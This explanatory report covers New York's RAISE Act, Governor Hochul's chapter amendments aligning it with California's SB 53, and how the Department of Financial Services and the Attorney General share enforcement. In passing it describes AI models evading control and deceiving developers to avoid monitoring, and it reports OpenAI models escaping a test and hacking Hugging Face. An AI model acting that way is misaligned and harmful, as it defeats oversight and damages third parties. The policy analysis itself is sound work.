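# The chapter amendments to New York's RAISE Act and the division of enforcement between the Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General

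## The RAISE Act, the companies it covers and the two agencies that oversee it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires the companies that train these models to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents to the state. The Legislature passed a first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite, bill S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In New York, this kind of rewrite is called a chapter amendment.

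The amendments replaced the text of the June 2025 bill with one that follows California's law on the same subject, SB 53, often word for word. They reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to administer the law, while the Attorney General kept the power to sue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

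### Which models, companies and risks the Act covers

The amended Act is Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate publishes the full text in S8828. Section 1420 contains the definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are examples. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

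A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to carry past 10^26 operations, months before the run reaches that total.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it, so the whole group's revenue counts for a small laboratory inside a big technology group. The June 2025 bill measured size by spending instead, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models. Under the revenue test, a laboratory that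 raises billions from investors but sells very little avoids the heaviest duties, which it would have had under the spending test along with all the others.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register with the state, so both are large frontier developers. A hypothetical start-up with $200 million in sales, no affiliates, and a training run under way that it plans to take past 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. A bank that offers its customers an assistant running on OpenAI's model is neither, however rich it is, because it has not trained a frontier model.

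The Act covers only frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State. A model sold to the general public over the internet will nearly always meet this condition. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing partnership.

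Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, and the definition is narrower than the phrase sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

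- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Wiley's summary adds the condition that evasion of control must show materially increased catastrophic risk. S8828 does not attach that condition to evasion of control, and the words come from the separate definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report.

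Section 1420 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1423, a fall in the value of a company's shares is not a loss of property, so a stock market crash after an AI failure could not by itself meet the billion-dollar threshold.

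A harm must meet all of these conditions, so many harms are excluded. Read literally, the cyberattack provision does not cover a billion-dollar hack in which a criminal directs the model at every step, because that direction counts as human supervision. The conditions also exclude biased hiring, lost jobs and harm to individual chatbot users. Other New York statutes address some of these harms. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) mentions one that requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to suicidal ideation.

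### What the Act requires of each class

Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving among other things the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to the DFS office within 72 hours, and tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury;
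- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a detailed account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year;
- add to each transparency report a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
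- send the DFS office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
- file a disclosure statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the law;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.

The prohibitions on false statements do not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that already issues a system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model, can include the contents of the transparency report in it. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years.

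Section 1427, which sets what the Attorney General can recover in court, mentions only large frontier developers. So although the hypothetical start-up above would break the law if it hid a critical safety incident, that section sets no fine for the breach.

### California's SB 53

Most of these duties come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it requires the same frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Developers send their confidential reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Only California's Attorney General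 can sue for the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers, and an employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York did not adopt that protection or California's choice of agency. New York also added two requirements that California lacks, the disclosure statement and the charge on large developers.

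### The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General

DFS regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in New York, including cryptocurrency businesses. The state created it in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. The governor appoints its head, the Superintendent of Financial Services, with the consent of the State Senate. The department gets most of its budget from assessments on the companies it regulates. The amended Act similarly requires large frontier developers to pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law.

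In testimony to the Legislature, the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) described its mission as building an "equitable, transparent, and resilient financial system", which is far removed from AI safety. Under the amended Act, it oversees large AI developers operating in New York whether or not they have anything to do with finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird observes. DFS does have experience handling companies' confidential filings, and some systems for doing so. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have. For expertise in frontier models, DFS has to rely on new staff. Its AI oversight office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time hire only in September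 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

The Attorney General, currently Letitia James, is the state's chief lawyer and brings and defends lawsuits on its behalf. New Yorkers elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, so she does not depend on the governor for her job. On 17 November 2026 James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. StateScoop reports that the new team will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and also work on privacy, cybersecurity and online scams.

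Supervising a company is a different job from suing it. A supervisor deals with the company continuously. It knows who the owners are, receives scheduled filings, writes rules about what the filings contain, and can question a named contact even when nobody suspects a breach. To sue, the Attorney General has to file a case accusing the company of breaking the law and prove it. The company can contest every point, and a court decides whether to award a penalty and how much. A supervisor may therefore hear of a problem long before there is enough evidence to take to court, while the threat of a suit gives the company a reason to file honestly.

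The amended Act doesn't fully separate the two agencies' jobs, since the DFS office can, after a hearing, fine a large developer that fails to register, files false information or doesn't pay its share. The office supervises developers less strictly than banks are supervised. S8828 gives it no power to approve a model before release or to block one on safety grounds.

### Chapter amendments

Chapter amendments get their name because New York numbers each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. A governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. To get changes, the governor signs the bill together with a memo outlining them, and the bill's sponsors agree to pass a second bill making those changes in the next session. Until the governor signs that second bill, the original text is the law. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the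 open-government group Reinvent Albany, concludes that this agreement is informal and not legally binding, but the group knew of no chapter amendment that lawmakers had stopped or a governor had vetoed.

Some of these amendments only correct drafting errors, such as a reference to the wrong section of law. Others address complaints from a state agency or an industry that a bill is unworkable. According to the employment law firm Littler, Hochul obtained an amendment to the Trapped at Work Act on the same December day as the RAISE Act deal. The Trapped at Work Act restricted contracts that make workers repay money if they leave early, and the governor objected that it would also have banned some voluntary tuition assistance.

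The practice has also become a way to reopen the substance of a bill after the Legislature has voted. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. It argues persuasively that a veto of a popular bill brings bad headlines, while an amendment lets the governor remove the parts that she or an affected industry dislikes and still lets the sponsors announce a new law. Sponsors who refuse risk a veto, and by late December they have little time to bargain. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who had gone through this process with several bills, told Bragg and Mellins that an amendment is better than a veto if it moves the issue forward, and that lawmakers can pursue the rest later.

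Critics reply that passing a half-measure kills the momentum to pass the rest. Their best example is the LLC Transparency Act of 2023, which would have listed the real owners of limited liability companies in a public database. The chapter amendment let only law enforcement and regulators see the names, and Reinvent Albany, which had campaigned for the bill, said it would have preferred an honest veto.

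These negotiations are private, and the exact terms become public only when lawmakers introduce the second bill. For the RAISE Act, they did so on 6 January 2026, eighteen days after the signing. Descriptions of the law published between those dates may not match the text Hochul signed. For example, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement, sets out duties for "large frontier AI developers". The signed bill didn't use that category and instead imposed duties on "large developers", defined by their spending on computing.

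## How the amendments were negotiated and enacted

### Passage and lobbying

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March 2025, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The Senate vote was 58 to 1.

The sponsors had already made concessions before the bill passed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores asked AI companies in his memo introducing the bill to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The 3 June version, published by the New York State Senate, still required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who spoke up. The text that passed nine days later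 had neither provision. Bores explained that New York labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the employee provisions.

The Legislature then waited six months to send the bill to Hochul, who received it on 9 December. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, by custom, the Legislature does not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it.

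Opponents used the time to press for a veto. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged one over the summer, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that by August two venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, were backing a campaign for a veto. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One of its contracts covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to campaign through social media and online petitions.

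Gounardes and Bores later said that their opponents had spent millions. The network's disclosed spending is well below that, but it leaves out Alphabet and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that the two companies concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one. The disclosed total also leaves out campaign money. Bores was running for Congress, and the political committee Leading the Future made him its first named target, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund the committee, which promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

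On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which the largest AI companies would have to obey from 1 January 2026 regardless of what New York did. Opponents of the New York bill, who until then could only ask Hochul to veto or weaken it, could now ask her to adopt California's law instead. By December, Tech:NYC was publicly asking her to do so.

### The governor's rewrite

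Hochul sent the sponsors her proposed changes on 9 December, the day the bill reached her. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, was first to report that she had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text substantially similar to California's. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) confirmed this from a copy of the draft. Her version removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, replaced the spending test with the revenue test, allowed 15 days for most incident reports instead of 72 hours, and capped the penalty at $1 million for any violation.

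The sponsors had meant to go further than California, and for several days a deal looked unlikely. People who had reviewed the draft told Lapowsky, a journalist writing for Transformer, that the governor's office had presented it as take-it-or-leave-it. One of them saw little difference between signing the draft and vetoing the bill. This view is reasonable because SB 53 binds the companies themselves, so a copy in New York would have repeated duties they were about to have under California's law. Its main effect would have been to let a second attorney general punish violations. City & State's sources said that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, and they thought a veto likely if the draft was the governor's final offer.

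People disagree about why Hochul began from the California text. Dayen pointed to money, noting that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for her. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week as her draft, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the ad had scared her. But the bill's supporters raised money for her too, including $250,000 at an event Bores held. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations have no effect on government decisions. The fundraisers are evidence that both camps had access to the governor, but they don't establish which argument persuaded her.

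Accounts differ on whether the draft matched the industry's position. Dayen wrote that it did what Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's sources said it went further than Tech:NYC wanted, because in talks with lawmakers the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that matching California would create a national standard in the absence of action by Congress.

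### What the sponsors won back

The two sides reached a deal within ten days. It kept the California text as its base, and the sponsors got several changes added to it, which City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and the sponsors' own announcement describe:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- The deadline also runs from the moment a company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't wait until it is certain.
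- A large developer's safety framework has to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk. California's law asks how it "approaches" them.
- A new office in DFS, which the developers pay for, administers the law and can write rules.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The sponsors took the reasonable-belief wording almost unchanged from their own June 2025 bill. The change from "approaches" to "handles" matters because the Act punishes a large developer for violating its own framework, and it is hard to violate a framework that only describes a general approach. A more detailed framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce.

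The sponsors failed to recover the spending test and the ban on unsafe releases. The ban could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Apart from the higher penalty, the provisions they won back concern how soon the state gets information, how much of it there is and who handles it. On 15 May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill to restore some of what was lost. It would have the DFS office set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the summary in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill's last recorded action was its referral to committee that day.

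### The governor's reasons and the reactions

Hochul signed the June 2025 bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. She wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She also wrote that the Legislature had agreed that developers would publish frameworks with standardized criteria and report incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office would receive the reports.

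The memorandum is an unreliable guide to the amended Act. It omits the Act's reasonable-belief trigger and starts the 72 hours only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The longer extract of the memorandum in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also includes a provision that would let a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. S8828 has no such provision.

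The complaint about specificity had some basis. The June 2025 bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but did not define "unreasonable" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). While the bill awaited signature, Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that this gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion. The foundation argued that because the bill had no metrics or probability thresholds, officials would decide what the law meant, sidelining the Legislature and the public. It also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported AI regulation, who had called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

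This objection is partly right, because a company about to release a model could not have known how much risk the law allowed. But the Attorney General could only have brought a lawsuit, and a judge would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, as courts routinely do in negligence cases. The foundation also expected agencies to set the standard by making rules, but the June 2025 bill gave no agency that power. The amended Act gives it to the DFS office.

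The amendments removed the vague standard by deleting the ban that contained it. They also made the duties more specific by replacing the bill's general description of a safety plan with ten topics that every framework must address. But a lack of specificity doesn't explain why the amendments cut penalties by 90% or measure a company by revenue instead of spending. Another of Hochul's stated aims explains those changes better. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her statement on the day of the signing, which praised the law as a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

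Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing on the same ground, calling alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanking the governor. The sponsors also claimed victory, but for nearly the opposite reason. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes told City & State that he and Bores had fought off an attempt by technology and venture capital firms to write their own safety laws, and had passed "the strongest law in the country". That last claim is defensible for incident reporting and supervision, but the New York law has no counterpart to California's protection for employees who report dangers.

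The San Francisco Public Press was much harsher, describing a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign on both coasts and arguing that New York, by copying 12 lines of California's text, had turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". The criticism fits three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because they require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. But companies must report the fourth kind even if nobody has been harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

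### S8828 in the Legislature

Sources give different dates for the chapter amendment's introduction because there were two identical bills. Davis Wright Tremaine gives 6 January 2026, the date FastDemocracy's *A 9449* (2026) lists for the Assembly version. The Senate version, which became law, is dated 8 January in its official text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The Senate passed S8828 without debate on 28 January by 58 to 1, the same margin as for the much stronger bill in June. The stenographic record, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), lists Senator Walczyk as the one opponent. He also cast the only vote against five other bills that afternoon, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI. The Assembly substituted S8828 for its own version on 25 February and passed it on 11 March, according to the history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate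 Bill 8828* (2026). The bill went to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

### What was law between the two signatures

From 19 December 2025, the enacted law was the June 2025 bill, with its release ban, spending test and penalties of up to $30 million. In early January, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the revisions Hochul had negotiated were "not yet part of the final enacted text". If the Legislature had not passed S8828, the original bill would have applied in full.

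At first nobody had to comply with the RAISE Act, because section 3 of the bill delayed its effect until "the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law". The ninetieth day after 19 December is 19 March 2026, so Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the signing, expected the law to be enforceable in the spring. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) lists 19 March as the start date for three other 2025 laws with chapter numbers close to the RAISE Act's, which fits this count, but it omits the RAISE Act without explanation.

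Section 3 of S8828 moved the start date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed S8828 eight days too late to prevent the earlier start on the ninetieth day, 19 March 2026. She could not have signed it in time, because it reached her only on 20 March. According to the wording of the two statutes, the June 2025 bill was therefore in force from 19 to 26 March. During that period, a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on such training had to have a published safety protocol for any model it deployed, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued over a breach.

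S8828 seems to assume that Hochul would sign it before the 2025 law took effect on 19 March. Section 3, which moves that law's start date to 1 January 2027, took effect immediately under section 5, while the replacement text in section 2 takes effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the 2025 law. Had she signed before 19 March, section 3 would have postponed a law that had not yet started, and the new text would have replaced the old on 1 January 2027, just as the old text took effect. Because she signed on 27 March, section 3 instead gave a future start date to a law that had already started.

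The sensible reading is that the June 2025 bill stopped applying on 27 March and the amended Act begins on 1 January 2027, because section 3 was meant only to postpone the law. A lawyer could argue that changing a start date that has already passed does not suspend a law in force, so the June 2025 bill would keep applying until the end of 2026. No official, law firm or journalist appears to have addressed this question, and there is no sign that the Attorney General has tried to enforce the original bill.

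## Which duties changed to match California's SB 53

The June 2025 bill would have barred a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for a mass-casualty or billion-dollar disaster. The amended Act sets no risk limit of its own. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, as SB 53 already does in California.

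### The three texts compared

The table compares SB 53 and the amended Act with the June 2025 bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) archives the Assembly's version of that bill, which is identical to the Senate's S6953-B.

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
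| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety document | A safety and security protocol that describes "reasonable protections" | A frontier AI framework on how the company "approaches" ten matters | A frontier AI framework on how the company "handles" the same ten matters, "in detail" |
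| Release documents | No public report, but records of tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | A transparency report, longer for large developers | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | No | No | No |
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal restrictions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Same as SB 53 |

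The amendments made the harm threshold stricter for developers in some ways and looser in others. The amended Act requires about half as many casualties, and it treats a model's evasion of human control as a danger in its own right. But it also requires the harm to come from a single incident, whereas under the June 2025 bill several smaller attacks with the same model could have added up to a critical harm. The bill also covered a model acting alone if its conduct would be almost any serious crime when done by a human. The amended Act limits that conduct to cyberattacks and four listed crimes.

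Summaries of the bill differ on whether it required third-party audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists them among the duties in the bill the Legislature had just passed, but the text that passed does not require them. The confusion probably comes from two earlier drafts, the New York State Senate's first print of March 2025 and the next version, S6953-A. Under both, an outside auditor would have seen unredacted documents each year and signed a report listing every breach found, and the company would have published that report with redactions.

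New York modeled its changes on a text that California had already narrowed. According to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee analysis, California's legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in order to address opponents' concerns.

All three texts allow redaction on similar grounds, but they differ in the state's access to the full document. Under the June 2025 bill, the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could ask for the safety protocol and receive it with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended Act requires the company to keep the full version, but section 1421 gives no agency a right to see it. The DFS office could partly fill this gap, because section 1429 lets it consider a rule requiring companies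 to send it their frameworks.

### What section 1421 requires

Section 1421 contains the Act's publication duties. A large frontier developer must describe in detail how it handles:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's best practices into its framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
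3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders;
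8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that its staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The second, third and fourth items are the core of a framework. For example, a company might set a threshold for models that could really help a novice make a dangerous virus. It would test each new model against the threshold, add safeguards such as filters if the model reached it, and have senior staff review the results before release. The Act requires the company to describe each of these steps, but the company chooses the threshold, the test and the strength of the safeguards.

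The Act also leaves third-party assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this and proposes mandatory independent assessments. A company that used no outside evaluators could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it uses none and explaining why.

#### Reviews and changes

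A large frontier developer must review its framework every year. Within 30 days of making any material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. The June 2025 bill also required a yearly review and publication of material changes, but it set no deadline for publication and did not require a justification.

However, the 30 days allow a company to change its framework and release a model before publishing the change. Suppose that a company's framework forbids it to release any model that passes a biology test, and a new model passes. The company could raise the passing score on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. Whether the release broke the framework depends on which version was binding on Tuesday, and section 1421 does not settle that. The transparency report would reveal some of this sooner, because the company must publish it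 by the time of the release and include a summary of the risk assessments.

#### Transparency reports

The basic transparency report, which every frontier developer owes, has seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages that the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
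- any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must summarize its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. Only these additional disclosures deal directly with danger, so a smaller frontier developer can comply in full without publishing anything about whether its model is safe.

The report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the amended Act defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff does not have to report on it. The June 2025 bill defined deployment more broadly to include a developer's own use of a model, with exceptions for work such as training and testing. Its ban could therefore have stopped a company from using an unreasonably risky model internally. The amended Act addresses internal use through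 the framework and confidential summaries to the DFS office.

#### False statements

The Act bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

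A statement must meet both conditions. If a chief executive sincerely told an interviewer that a model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, but had never looked at the test results, the statement would be in good faith but probably unreasonable. It would not have breached the June 2025 bill, which prohibited only knowing falsehoods in or about the documents it required. The new rule also covers careless statements, and it applies wherever a statement is made. However, the June 2025 bill expressly covered misleading omissions, which the amended Act does not mention.

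### From a state standard to a company's own plan

The June 2025 bill held companies to a loose standard set by the state. A safety protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the company carried them out. The company also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not deploy the model if deployment would still create an unreasonable risk. A court could have judged whether the company had done enough to meet each requirement, so a company that fully followed a bad protocol could still have broken the law.

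Under the amended Act, a court mostly compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release and skips it once, it has violated the Act. If another developer promises only to consider outside testing, then considers it, decides against it and releases its model untested, it probably hasn't violated the Act, even if its model is just as dangerous.

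This gives companies a reason to promise less. The requirement to write "in detail" limits how vague a framework can be, and publication lets customers, journalists and researchers compare companies' promises, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

S8828 presents this approach as a way to make existing practice uniform. Its legislative findings state that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". The law requires publication and makes it punishable for developers to break the promises in their frameworks.

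### Whether the rewrite weakened the law

The strongest evidence that the chapter amendments weakened the RAISE Act is that they removed the deployment ban and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. The state could have used either to object to a release that was consistent with the company's own plan. The amendments also ended the state's access to nearly complete safety protocols and the requirement that companies keep test records that would let an outsider repeat their tests. The Attorney General could have used these documents to check a company's claims.

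The ban took up only a few lines of the bill, but a company deciding whether to release a borderline model would have cared more about it than about the paperwork requirements, because the ban could make the release illegal. Some defenders would reply that the ban was never the main part of the bill. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading written while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, called it "centrally a transparency bill", which is a fair description of most of the text.

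Critics had raised the same complaint about the California model. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency and reporting.

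Events in 2026 strengthened the critics' case. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted a stronger version. New York had copied SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident before the hack.

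The case for the rewrite begins with the difficulty of writing good safety rules for a technology that changes every few months. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) develops this argument more fully in discussing SB 53. It says lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Requiring companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, it argues, uses the companies' expertise and produces the knowledge that later rules will need.

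A company can also tell more easily whether it is complying. Before a release, it can check that it has published a framework covering ten matters and followed it, whereas it could not have been sure what counted as an "unreasonable risk." Because Illinois has now passed a similar law, a developer can prepare much the same documents for New York, California and Illinois.

These are good reasons for requiring frameworks, but weaker reasons for dropping the ban. New York could have kept a minimum standard and made it clearer, for instance by letting the DFS office define it, as Gounardes proposed in his May 2026 bill. The approach Ziosi and colleagues defend also depends on the government being able to verify companies' claims, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York's text is weak on verification because it includes no audit and no express right to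 see unredacted frameworks. The rewrite made the law clearer and extended it to more companies, but weakened its control over dangerous releases.

Consistency with California may also be temporary. The title of the Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". If California adopts such standards, New York will have to amend its law again or accept that the two laws differ.

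### What a company that complies with SB 53 must add

Consider a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue that has complied with SB 53 since January 2026. It has a framework on its website, publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, and sends summaries of internal-use risk to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its lawyers' list for New York might look like this:

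- **Framework:** keep the ten headings, but add detail wherever the text describes only a general approach.
- **Transparency reports:** change nothing, because the required contents are the same.
- **Internal-use summaries:** send them to the DFS office as well, and get its agreement to any schedule other than quarterly.
- **Incidents:** prepare to report within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- **Registration:** file a disclosure statement and pay the fee assessment.
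- **Future rules:** watch for additional reporting or publication requirements from the DFS office.

The first item probably takes the most writing. A company might write in its framework that it "takes a risk-based approach to biological misuse". For New York, it should name the tests it runs, the result that triggers action, the safeguards that follow and the person who decides whether to release the model.

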